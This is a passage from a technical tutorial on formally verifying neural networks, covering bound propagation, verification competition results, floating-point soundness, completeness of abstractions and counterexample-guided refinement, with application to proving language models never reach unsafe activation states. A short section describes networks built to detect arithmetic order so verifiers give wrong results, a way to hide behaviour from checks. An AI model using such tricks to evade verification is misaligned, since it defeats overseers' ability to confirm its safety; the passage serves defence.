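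Clarke and colleagues call an abstraction "appropriate" for a claim if all the states in a cell agree on every basic property that the claim mentions. The one-neuron model meets this condition because U begins exactly where the danger does. If the danger began at 0.9 instead, M would contain both safe and unsafe states. A model that labeled M safe because its midpoint is safe would miss the unsafe states in M, even if all its transitions were correct. The analyst could split M at 0.9, or count all of M as unsafe and accept more false alarms.

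Clusters of a language model's activations rarely line up exactly with a property such as harmlessness. An analyst might label a cluster "harmless" because nearly all of its recorded states were harmless, but a proof can't rely on that label if even one state in the cluster, recorded or not, is harmful.

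## Computing sound bounds for real networks

In the one-neuron network, the two endpoints of each cell determined its image. With thousands of neurons, the analyst instead encloses the image in a simple shape, and a tighter shape adds fewer false transitions.

### Intervals

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a layer of two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

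A probe adds the two activations and flags the state if the total is above 2.5. The safety claim is that no input in this domain leads to a flagged state.

Interval propagation replaces every number with a range. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU both activations lie between 0 and 2. The computed range for their total is therefore 0 to 4, which is too wide to prove the claim.

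The true maximum is 2. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so no input produces the state (2, 2). The intervals still allow it because they bound each neuron separately. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this oversized box and enlarge it further. Albarghouthi grants that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but finds that they work well in practice. Intervals also take very little computation, since each layer needs only a lowest and a highest value per neuron.

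### Linear bounds

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) recover some of the lost connection, and the leading tools still build on them. For each neuron, they store a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on its value, both written in terms of the previous layer.

When z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1, which meets it at both ends. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

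h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding the two lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The x₂ terms cancel because the formulas keep the connection that the intervals lost. In a deeper network, the tool substitutes one layer's formulas into the next until only the inputs are left.

The bound of 3 is still too high because the straight line overestimates the ReLU in the middle. At z = 0 the line gives 1, while the neuron outputs 0. This error arises only for neurons that are on for some inputs and off for others. If a neuron is always on or always off across the domain, its formula is exact.

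Zonotopes are an alternative to pairs of formulas. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope represents each activation as a center plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Several neurons can share a variable, which captures how their activations vary together. Multiplying by constants and adding introduce no error, but each undecided ReLU adds a new variable for its approximation error. In the example, a zonotope also gives an upper bound of 3.

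### Branch and bound

A ReLU is exactly linear once its sign is known. Branch and bound splits the domain into cases with known signs and bounds each case separately:

- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, h₁ is 0. The total is then just h₂, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. But h₂ still has only its straight-line bound, so the total could be as high as 3, and this case needs another split.
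  - If x₁ − x₂ is positive too, the total is 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - Otherwise h₂ is 0 and the total is x₁ + x₂, which is again at most 2.

Three finished cases cover the whole domain, so the total never exceeds 2 and the claim is true.

For ReLU networks, this procedure is complete given unlimited time, because fixing every neuron's sign leaves only linear formulas. But 300 neurons have more than 10^90 on/off patterns. Singh and colleagues note that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, good bounds settle most cases long before the tool splits every neuron.

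An attack searches for the worst input, and its result shows how loose a bound could be. In the example, the input (1, 1) gives a total of 2, so the linear bound of 3 can be at most 1 too high. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) brackets every result this way, which also helps catch bugs, because the verifier would have to be wrong if an attack found a result worse than the proven bound.

### Attention, softmax and normalization

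The attention layers of a transformer, through which each token draws on other tokens, multiply activations by each other, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies them by constants. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes an attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax. Bounding a product easily loses the relationship between its factors, which can make the bounds looser. For example, if a number lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as unrelated gives −1 to 1.

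Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a token attends to two others, and both scores are between 0 and 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. If both of the other tokens carry the value 10, the weighted average is always 10. But bounding each weight separately leaves out the constraint that the weights add up to 1, so the computed range for the average is 5.4 to 14.6.

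*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to avoid this particular loss. It proves that in the worst case, every score is at either the minimum or the maximum of its range. With 100 tokens there are 2^100 such combinations, but after sorting the tokens by value, only about 100 combinations can be the worst. This gives the tightest sound bound possible from score ranges alone. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values. The experiments used small attention models for images.

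Normalization subtracts the average of a token's activations and divides by their spread. If the bounds allow a spread anywhere between 0.01 and 1, the result can vary by a factor of 100. Normalization also helps when building an abstraction, because it limits the length of the vector. Before any learned rescaling, a normalized vector of 3,584 numbers is never longer than about 60.

Splitting can make the bounds exact for ReLUs but not for these operations, because an exponential cannot be divided into finitely many straight pieces. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* compared its linear bounds with an exact solver's results on a small ReLU network, and the two agreed. It had no exact solver to compare with for its softmax transformer.

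### From bounds to transitions

The same calculation gives sound transitions between clusters or probe regions. The analyst encloses a region in a box or zonotope, propagates that enclosure through the network for every input in the stated domain, and records a transition to every region the result intersects.

For a probe, this means bounding its score, as in the example. For k-means clusters, it means comparing distances. Let *b* and *c* be two cluster centers. A state *h* is closer to *c* than to *b* when the following difference is positive:

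‖h − b‖² − ‖h − c‖² = 2(c − b)·h + ‖b‖² − ‖c‖²

The squares of *h* cancel, so the right-hand side is linear in *h* and a verifier can bound it like any probe score. If its lowest possible value is above zero, the analyst can leave out the transition to *b*.

With centers at (0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), the border between the two clusters is the line h₁ + h₂ = 2.5, which is also the probe's boundary. The squared distance to the second center minus the squared distance to the first is 12.5 − 5(h₁ + h₂). This difference could be as low as −7.5 under the interval upper bound of 4 on h₁ + h₂, and as low as −2.5 under the linear bound of 3, so with either bound the analyst has to record a transition to the second cluster. After branch and bound, the difference is at least 2.5, so the analyst can leave that transition out.

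The outer cells of a k-means clustering are unbounded, so the analyst has to cut them off at some distance and assign everything beyond it to the unsafe catch-all cell. The analyst can use bounds on the earlier layers or a normalization step to show that no state lies beyond that distance.

In recurrent networks, each step starts from the bounds computed for the previous one, so errors in the bounds can grow with the length of the text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested models with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep. Neither intervals nor zonotopes of limited size gave a guarantee for unlimited steps, and it is an open question whether any other shape of fixed size would. Transitions between cells avoid this growth because every step starts again from a whole cell, but this also allows paths that the network cannot take.

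### What the best tools can verify

An annual competition tests how much these methods can verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. The next year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds, without splitting, settled 1,551 but proved only 544.

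The table shows some of the winner's results. "Settled" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | What each claim covers | Time limit per claim | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a space of two to six dimensions | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
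| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box in a 30-dimensional space | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one image, from a single pixel to all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | Not listed | Small changes to one image | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
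| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to one image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

On the collision-avoidance networks, where verification originally took from seconds to days, the winner often needed about two seconds. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the tool proved all 18 claims about it. Some claims remain hard to verify even when a network has been trained to be provable. In a separate run over 60,000 claims about the networks in the sixth row, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each.

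Most of the image claims cover only the neighborhood of a single image. A transition between clusters must hold for an entire region, as the controllers' safety certificates do. Those certificates even include the invariance property that an abstraction needs, which is that no step leaves the safe set. But they cover at most six dimensions. Cutting each of six ranges in half gives 64 boxes, while doing the same for 3,584 activations gives more than 10^1,000. Sound transitions are therefore realistic for controllers and small recurrent networks, or for small neighborhoods inside a larger model's clusters. None of these results comes close to bounding a whole k-means cell of a large language model.

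The proofs for the sentence classifiers cover less than a general claim about language. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the competition verifies only the small network that classifies the vector. Each proof covers every vector in a box just large enough to hold the vectors of a sentence and its generated variations. The vector of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

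The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalization with one using fixed constants. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 claims about them. The test could hardly expose a false proof, because the designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong answers on other tasks.

For language models, bounds exist on larger networks but cover less of each one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention under small changes to the vectors in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and twelve layers. In the second layer, for changes of size 0.001, its zonotope method certified 47.9% of 480 statements, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. The method also worked in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a model nearly three times as large. *The Misery of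 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a proposal from the makers of a competing tool for large GPT models.

### Proofs and rounding errors

Rounding can break a proof that treats the network's numbers as exact. A common 32-bit format cannot distinguish 100,000,001 from 100,000,000. If a computer adds a neuron's inputs 1, 100 million and −100 million in that order, the first sum rounds to 100 million and the neuron outputs 0, but it outputs 1 if the computer adds the two large numbers first.

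Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They found inputs to an ordinary trained network that violated robustness claims a complete verifier had "proved". They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers.

Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic is one source of error. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, a tool that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the paper's preliminary tests on problems with known answers, several leading verifiers gave unsound results. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, also rounds outward when it runs on a CPU. Its GPU version can't guarantee outward rounding because it relies on a software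 library that offers no control over rounding.

Even with perfect rounding, a verifier's bounds may not contain the deployed network's output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes bounds on the exact output from bounds on the output that a real machine computes. In the example above, a verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets an interval containing only 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic, but a machine that adds in the other order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

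Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like that, but someone who wants to hide a behavior from a verifier could build one. A developer can reduce the risk by naming the hardware and software in the claim and leaving a margin that covers every order of operations the system might use. Ladner and colleagues use a fixed software version to check counterexamples and acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

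Bugs in the tools add to the problem. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a task with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A reviewer should therefore ask which program produced a proof and whether the proof has been checked independently.

### What AI-written proofs could change

Proving ordinary software correct used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the size of the result. The proofs guarantee that the programs finish without a crash or memory error, but only for 239 test entry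 points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models suit this work even though they make mistakes, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. The model can then try again.

AI could do much of the human work of verifying neural networks. It could prove that a rule for bounding softmax is sound, that a verifier's code follows the rule, or that rounding errors stay below some limit. Each proof about an operation would apply to every network that uses it. *TorchLean* (2026) provides some of the groundwork by formalizing neural networks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. AI already writes verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was developed over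 two months with Claude Code and settled only 56 fewer claims than the winner in the main track.

The verifier must still calculate bounds separately for each network. A programmer usually knows why a loop never runs past the end of a list, and a proof can state that reason. A trained network has millions of constants and no such reason behind them, so the verifier has to work through them case by case. AI may find better bounding shapes or better places to split, but because the problem is NP-complete, no fast method works for every network unless P = NP. People also still have to write the specification.

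The claim also has to be true, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 claims about sentence classifiers. When Claude found a bug in a library, someone could patch a few lines and keep most of the proof. But retraining a network can change every weight, and the verifier then has to recompute all the bounds.

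## When an alarm from the abstraction is real

With the cells L, M and U, the abstraction of the one-neuron network raises a true alarm about the unsafe cell U when the starting states range from 0 to 0.82, but a false one when they range from 0 to 0.7. A sound abstraction can raise this false alarm unless it is also complete.

### Completeness as an equation

For a set S of concrete states, let A(S) = γ(α(S)), the set of all states that share a label with some state in S. This rounds S up to whole cells, so if S contains only 0.3, A(S) is all of L. As before, f(S) is the set of states the network can reach from S in one step.

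Someone who knows S exactly can apply f first and round up afterwards, which gives A(f(S)). Someone who knows only the labels has to round up before applying f as well, which gives A(f(A(S))). An abstraction is complete if the two results are the same:

A(f(S)) = A(f(A(S)))

In symbols, this is A∘f = A∘f∘A. The right side always contains the left, because rounding up first can only add states. If a cell appears only on the right, the labels allow a one-step move from S into that cell that the network can't make.

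*Global completeness* requires the equation to hold for every set S, while *local completeness* requires it only for one chosen set, such as the starting states. *Local Completeness Logic on Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Milanese and Ranzato, 2022) describes the local version as having no false alarms on the given preconditions.

The table shows whether the equation holds for the starting states from 0 to 0.7, before and after the analyst splits M at 0.75. M₁ is the part of M up to 0.75, and M₂ is the rest.

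| | Cells L, M, U | Cells L, M₁, M₂, U |
|---|---|---|
| f(S) | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Cells in A(f(S)) | L, M | L, M₁ |
| A(S) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| f(A(S)) | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Cells in A(f(A(S))) | L, M, U | L, M₁ |

With the original cells, the two sides differ by U, which is the false alarm. After the cut, they agree. One step also takes the range from 0 to 0.75 to the range from 0 to 0.7, so the first range is an invariant and the network never reaches U.

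Any cut from 0.7 to 0.8 would work, because a cut at *c* gives an invariant if f(c) = 2c − 0.8 is at most *c*, which is true when *c* ≤ 0.8. With a cut at exactly 0.7, the starting set consists of whole cells, so rounding up changes nothing and the equation holds, but this covers only the first step.

### Confirming an alarm with real runs

An analyst can check local completeness by combining bounds with test runs. Exact or slightly loose bounds give a list of cells that contains everything on the right-hand side. If the analyst finds a state in S that moves into each cell on the list, the two sides must be equal. After the cut at 0.75, the list is L and M₁. Two runs are enough, because the starting state 0.3 moves to 0, which is in L, and 0.68 moves to 0.56, which is in M₁. With the original cells, the analyst would also need a starting state that moves into U, and there is none.

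Milanese and Ranzato build on a logic by Bruni and colleagues that applies a similar idea to whole programs. Each proof produces a set of results that the program can actually reach and that touches the same cells as the full set of results. Any violation in this set is real. If the set contains no violations and the safe region consists of whole cells, the program is correct.

For an alarm several steps into a run to be real, the equation has to hold at every step for the set of states the network can be in at that step. If the analyst also uses the shortest sound list of successors, the abstract labels at each step match the cells the network can occupy. If U is among those labels, some run has entered U.

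An alarm can be true even when the equation fails. For starting states from 0 to 0.82, the original abstraction has a path that reaches U in one step, but the fastest real run takes four steps to get there. The network is therefore unsafe, although its real runs don't follow the abstraction's path.

### Complete verifiers

In neural network verification, "complete" also describes a verifier that always returns a correct yes or no, given enough time, as branch and bound does for ReLU networks. This meaning applies to a procedure, whereas the equation describes a set of cells together with a step function. A model checker always gives a correct answer about the model with cells L, M and U, but that model still raises a false alarm about the network.

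A complete verifier can still help test an abstraction for completeness. For each cell, it can check whether some state in S moves into that cell, which is an ordinary verification question. It can settle this for one step of a ReLU network if S and the cells are bounded by straight edges.

The search for an invariant can also be incomplete. *Elusive but Coverable* cites an essay by Monniaux on this problem. An analysis that uses widening, a shortcut that jumps to a larger set so that the calculation finishes, can miss an invariant that its labels can express. A small, seemingly irrelevant change to the program may change the result.

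### Predicting every step exactly

The cut at 0.75 does not make the abstraction globally complete. The state 0.8 in M₂ stays where it is, but other states in M₂ move to M₁ or U. For a partition into cells, global completeness requires all states in a cell to move into a single cell, so that each label determines the next one.

To find the coarsest partition of this kind that still separates safe from unsafe states, start with just two cells, 0 to 1 and U. States above 0.9 move into U and the other safe states do not, so the partition needs a cut at 0.9. States above 0.85 move above 0.9, which requires a cut at 0.85. The next cuts are at 0.825 and 0.8125, and the *n*th is at

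0.8 + 0.2/2ⁿ

Each new cell contains the states that enter U after the same number of steps. States between 0.9 and 1 take one step, states between 0.85 and 0.9 take two, and so on. Merging two of these cells would give one label to states that take different numbers of steps. States of 0.8 or less never enter U and can share a cell. The cuts get ever closer to 0.8 without reaching it, so the partition has infinitely many cells.

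One cut was enough for the safety claim about starting states from 0 to 0.7 because the claim needs only an invariant, which doesn't require the abstraction to match the dynamics exactly. After two steps every run is in L, but the one-cut abstraction still allows M₁. This mismatch doesn't affect the claim because M₁ is safe and inside the invariant.

*Making Abstract Domains Condensing* gives the general rule that an abstraction complete for each step is also exact about the end result of repeating the steps, but an abstraction can be exact about the end result without being complete for each step. Here, the one-cut abstraction lists exactly the cells that the network visits from the starting set, L and M₁, even though some of its steps are inexact. Clusters that predict the next cluster poorly can therefore still support a "never" claim if their transitions are sound and keep every run away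 from the unsafe cells.

### Adding or removing labels

The *complete shell* of an abstraction is the coarsest refinement that is complete, so it adds the least information needed. Among partitions, the shell of the two-cell abstraction above is the infinite partition. Giacobazzi and Ranzato explain in *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* that a shell exists whenever the function meets a mild continuity condition. The step function f of any network meets this condition because f(S) is the set of states that the members of S move to.

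Removing information can also make an abstraction complete. Giacobazzi and Ranzato label integers as "zero", "zero or more", "zero or less", "any" or "0 to 9". The product of 2 and 3 is 6, which fits the label "0 to 9". But if we know only that both factors lie between 0 and 9, the product could be as high as 81, so its label must be "zero or more". Deleting "0 to 9" removes this mismatch and makes the remaining labels complete for multiplication. These labels form the *complete core*, the most detailed simplification of the original set that is complete.

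Merging L, M and U into one cell would also satisfy the equation, but the abstraction could no longer express the safety claim. Completeness is useful only if the labels still separate safe states from unsafe ones.

### Strong preservation and bisimulation

An abstract model *strongly preserves* a logic if it agrees with the real system on every formula of that logic. If a model is only sound, a "never" claim that is true in the model is also true of the real system, but one that is false in the model may still be true of the system. Strong preservation guarantees that a claim that is false in the model is false of the system too.

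Ranzato and Tapparo, in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, prove that strong preservation and complete shells are closely linked. For any logic that includes "and", the coarsest abstraction that strongly preserves it is the complete shell for the logic's operators. Their theorem uses *forward completeness*, whose equation is

f∘A = A∘f∘A

This requires that applying the operation to a set the labels can express always gives another set they can express.

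An abstraction can have one kind of completeness without the other. The sign of an integer determines the sign of its square, so the labels "negative", "zero" and "positive" satisfy the original equation for squaring. They are not forward complete, because the squares of the positive integers are 1, 4, 9 and so on, and no sign label describes exactly that set. Adding a label for these squares would require another for the fourth powers, then another for the eighth powers, without end.

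For steps between cells, the relevant operation is pre(B), the set of states that can move into B. In the one-neuron network, pre(U) is everything above 0.9. Two cells cannot express this set, so the shell has to add a cut at 0.9, and repeating the calculation adds cuts at 0.85, 0.825 and so on. For partitions, forward completeness for pre is the same condition as completeness for forward steps: all states in a cell must be able to move into the same cells.

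This condition is the core of *bisimulation*, a standard test of whether two states behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same basic properties and, for every transition from either state, the other has a transition to a bisimilar state. Ranzato and Tapparo prove that a partition is a bisimulation exactly when it is forward complete for the basic properties and for pre. If every state has finitely many successors, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of CTL, a logic for claims about what happens on all runs or on some runs. A bisimulation can therefore support claims that something never happens and claims that it can happen.

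A less expressive logic may need far fewer cells. CTL needs the whole infinite partition because it can express "unsafe in exactly two steps". A logic that can express only whether a run ever reaches a given set needs three cells in this example: 0 to 0.8, above 0.8 to 1, and U. An alarm from this three-cell model is real for every starting set. Ranzato and Tapparo's *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* gives an efficient algorithm that refines partitions for such a logic. But finding the cut at 0.8 requires working out which starting states are safe, which is the original problem.

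In some cases no table of transitions between labels is accurate enough. Ranzato and Tapparo's example is a British traffic light, which goes from red to red-and-yellow, green, yellow and back to red. Red and red-and-yellow are labelled "stop", and green and yellow are labelled "go". Two steps after any state, the light always has the other label. But if a table lets each label lead only to the other, two steps lead back to the starting label, which is wrong. Letting "stop" also lead to itself doesn't fix this, because the table still allows a two-step path that stays in "stop". An abstraction that computes the two-step jump directly always gives the correct label.

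### Limits that apply to all programs

The only sets of labels that are complete for every program are the trivial ones, where either every state has its own label or all states share one. Otherwise, there are at least two cells, B and C, and some cell contains at least two states. Let S be that cell with one state *a* removed, and take a program that sends *a* to B and every other state to C. From S, the program can only reach C. But rounding S up to whole cells puts *a* back, so the abstraction also lists B.

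*Elusive but Coverable*, from July 2026, examines local completeness, the weaker demand that an abstraction be complete on a single starting set. Unless the abstraction has only one label or already describes the starting set exactly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is locally complete. If the starting set is also nonempty, any program that lists only locally complete programs misses some, and an algorithm can find one that it missed. The same is true of locally incomplete programs.

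The paper also proves that, for most abstractions used in practice, a mechanical rewriting turns any program into a locally complete one by suppressing the outputs that cause false alarms. Suppose the starting set contains only 0 and 10, the labels are ranges, and the program outputs 100 on input 7 but runs forever on every other input. The range from 0 to 10 includes 7, so the analysis includes 100 as a possible output, even though neither starting value can produce it. The rewritten program runs forever on 7 as well, which removes the false alarm.

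The rewriting never changes what a program does on the starting set, and it does not change the behavior of programs that were already locally complete. The rewritten programs therefore include one for every function that a locally complete program can compute, even though no list can contain all the locally complete programs.

### Limits for one fixed network

The equation, the theorem about shells and the link to bisimulation apply directly to a single network. The impossibility results concern methods that must work for all programs, so they don't rule out a useful complete abstraction of a particular network. The three-cell model is one such abstraction for claims about which states the one-neuron network reaches.

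The argument with state *a* has a counterpart for networks. A few ReLUs can make an output jump within a narrow range of inputs, and the jump causes a false alarm if that range lies inside a cell but outside the starting set. Retraining could create such a jump, so an analyst who has shown that an abstraction is complete for one version of a network needs to check it again for the next.

On a real computer, a network with a fixed-size state has finitely many states, so refinement always ends. With 32-bit numbers, neighboring values near 0.8 are about 0.00000006 apart, and the one-neuron network's exact partition stops at about two dozen cells. In general, Ranzato and Tapparo show that the basic Paige–Tarjan algorithm, which computes the coarsest bisimulation, takes at most as many rounds as there are states. For a hidden state with thousands of activations, that bound is far too large to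 help. If a recurrent network had unlimited precision, it could imitate any computer program, and there would be no general method for answering some questions about its runs of unlimited length.

Even in a tiny finite system, a check that works with sets of states can reject a true claim. Giacobazzi and Ranzato consider a system with two states. From state 1 it can stay or move to state 2, and it can never leave state 2. Every run from state 1 therefore either stays in state 1 forever or eventually stays in state 2 forever. The check tests the two halves of this claim separately and rejects the claim because neither half holds for every run.

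For the paper's full language of claims, which covers both past and future, only keeping entire runs instead of states removes all such errors. A "never enters U" claim avoids the problem because it has no "or" with alternatives to separate. A claim that a language model's reply "either always refuses or eventually warns the user" could run into it, since sampling allows many continuations from the same state.

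## Refining the abstraction from false counterexamples

When a sound abstraction raises an alarm, the analyst must determine whether the alarm is real and, if not, which cell to split. Cutting M at 0.75 worked for the one-neuron network because we already knew how the network behaved. Counterexample-guided refinement automates the search for such cuts, using each false alarm to decide where to cut next.

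### The loop

Clarke and colleagues designed the method for hardware and software. For a "never" claim, it works like this:

1. Build a sound abstraction and have a model checker search it for a path to an unsafe cell. If there is no such path, the claim is true of the real system, and the loop stops.
2. If there is one, take that path, a list of cells, as the counterexample.
3. Replay the path on the real system. Take all starting states in the first cell, apply one real step, and keep only the results that lie in the second cell. Do the same for each later cell.
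4. If any states remain in the last cell, a real run follows the path. Report the violation and stop.
5. If the states run out earlier, the counterexample is spurious. Split the last cell that still had states in it, so that this path can't occur again, and go back to step 1.

In their 2003 paper, Clarke and colleagues call the cell in step 5 the failure state and sort its concrete states into three kinds. The replay reached the *dead-end states*, but none of them can move into the next cell on the path. *Bad states* can move into the next cell, which is why the abstraction has that transition, but the replay did not reach them. The rest are *irrelevant*. A split removes the counterexample if no new cell contains both dead-end and bad states.

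In the traffic light example, where green and yellow share the label "go", the false alarm is a run that stays in "go" forever. The replay moves from red to green to yellow, then stops because yellow leads back to red, which is outside "go". Yellow is the dead-end state and green is the bad state, so the split gives each color its own label again.

Clarke and colleagues show that an alarm about an endless loop can be checked by replaying the loop *k* + 1 times, where *k* is the number of states in the loop's smallest cell. A run that passes through that cell *k* + 1 times must visit one of its states twice, and it can then repeat the steps between those two visits forever. This argument doesn't work if every cell in the loop has infinitely many states.

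### Running the loop on one neuron

With starting states from 0 to 0.7 and the cells L, M and U, the model checker finds the path from M to U. The starting states in M range from 0.5 to 0.7, and one step takes them to values between 0.2 and 0.6, which are all outside U. The alarm is therefore false, and M is the failure state.

| States in M | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Dead-end | Starting states, but they don't move into U |
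| Above 0.7, up to 0.9 | Irrelevant | Not starting states, and they don't move into U |
| Above 0.9, up to 1 | Bad | They move into U, but they are not starting states |

A cut anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 separates the dead-end states from the bad ones and removes this alarm. A cut from 0.7 to 0.8 also finishes the proof, because the lower part of M then leads only to L and back to itself.

A cut at 0.9 does not end the refinement loop. The lower part of M now extends from 0.5 to 0.9, and its states above 0.85 move into the upper part, which leads to U. The model checker therefore finds a new path that is one step longer. The replay shows that this alarm is false too, and the bad states are now those between 0.85 and 0.9. If the analyst cuts at 0.85, the next alarm leads to a cut at 0.825, then 0.8125, and so on. Each split removes the alarm that prompted it, but the loop never ends because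 these cuts, which are those of the infinite exact partition, approach 0.8 without reaching it.

A single cut above 0.8 does not prevent a proof. After cutting at 0.9, the analyst can put the next cut anywhere from 0.7 to 0.85, and the proof is finished once a cut is at 0.8 or below. The endless series of cuts comes from always cutting right beside the bad states, which leaves the irrelevant states grouped with the dead-end ones. The program by Clarke and colleagues groups the irrelevant states with the bad ones instead, so here it would cut at 0.7 and finish the proof after one split.

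They mention the opposite grouping as another option, and neither grouping is best for every system. If a network's runs rise gradually toward a safe limit without ever reaching it, cutting right beside the dead-end states could also produce an endless series of cuts, each a little higher than the last.

The refinement loop always ends for the systems Clarke and colleagues considered, because those systems have finitely many states. Every cell must keep at least one state, so the number of splits is limited. A network on a real computer has such a limit too, but it is usually too large to be useful.

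Cells with many dimensions also make it harder to choose a good split. In the method of Clarke and colleagues, each cut groups the values of one variable or of a few related ones. In their example with two variables of three values each, one grouping produces six cells and another only four, although both separate the dead-end states from the bad ones. They prove that finding the split with the fewest cells is NP-hard. The irrelevant states, which are neither dead-end nor bad, make the problem hard. Without them, a fast algorithm can find the single best split.

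Simple rules can still work well. Clarke and colleagues tried theirs on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia chip with about 500 registers, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. Their program needed three refinements and found a bug nobody had noticed.

### What a stopped loop shows

The loop can end with a proof or with a real violation. For example, the one-neuron network becomes unsafe if it can start anywhere from 0 to 0.82. Suppose the model checker always returns a shortest path and the analyst always cuts right beside the bad states, a rule that never finishes the proof for the safe network. The first three counterexamples are false and lead to cuts at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. The fourth is real, because the run 0.82, 0.84, 0.88, 0.96, 1.12 follows its path into U.

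This run passes through 0.96, which was a bad state in the first round. "Bad" therefore means only that the replay of one particular path did not reach the state, and a longer run may still reach it.

If time runs out before the loop finishes, the safety claim remains undecided. After two splits, the analyst has the same cells and the same alarm whether the starting states end at 0.7 or at 0.82. Every replay so far has failed in both cases, yet one network is safe and the other is not, so a long list of false alarms is not evidence of safety. The unfinished abstraction still proves the weaker claim that no run enters U within two steps, because its shortest path to U takes three.

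In a large network, the replay may be inconclusive because the analyst can usually compute only a set that contains all the states the replay should reach, and perhaps others. If this set becomes empty, the alarm is false. If it doesn't, it may contain only states that no run reaches, so the analyst still has to find an actual input that follows the path. For clusters of a language model's activations, this would mean finding a prompt that takes the model through the listed clusters in order.

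### Merging neurons

Replaying a counterexample is much easier if the abstraction is itself a neural network. Several methods merge neurons to get a smaller network and then verify it. A counterexample is then an ordinary input, and the analyst can replay it by running the original network once.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, describe a way to refine an abstraction from false counterexamples for ReLU networks with a single output, where the claim is that the output never exceeds some limit. They merge neurons to make a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, so if the smaller network stays within the limit, the original does too.

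A neuron can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method therefore first replaces such a neuron with copies that each keep only some of its outgoing connections. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising the copy's value can only push the output in one direction. This can make the network up to four times larger but doesn't change what it computes.

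Two neurons in the same layer can then merge if their outgoing weights have the same sign and they push the output in the same direction. If they push it up, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights for each incoming connection. If they push it down, it takes the smaller. In both cases, it adds their outgoing weights.

Consider three neurons that all push the output up. Their incoming weights come from an example by Elboher and colleagues, but here all the outgoing weights are 1:

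a = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

b = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

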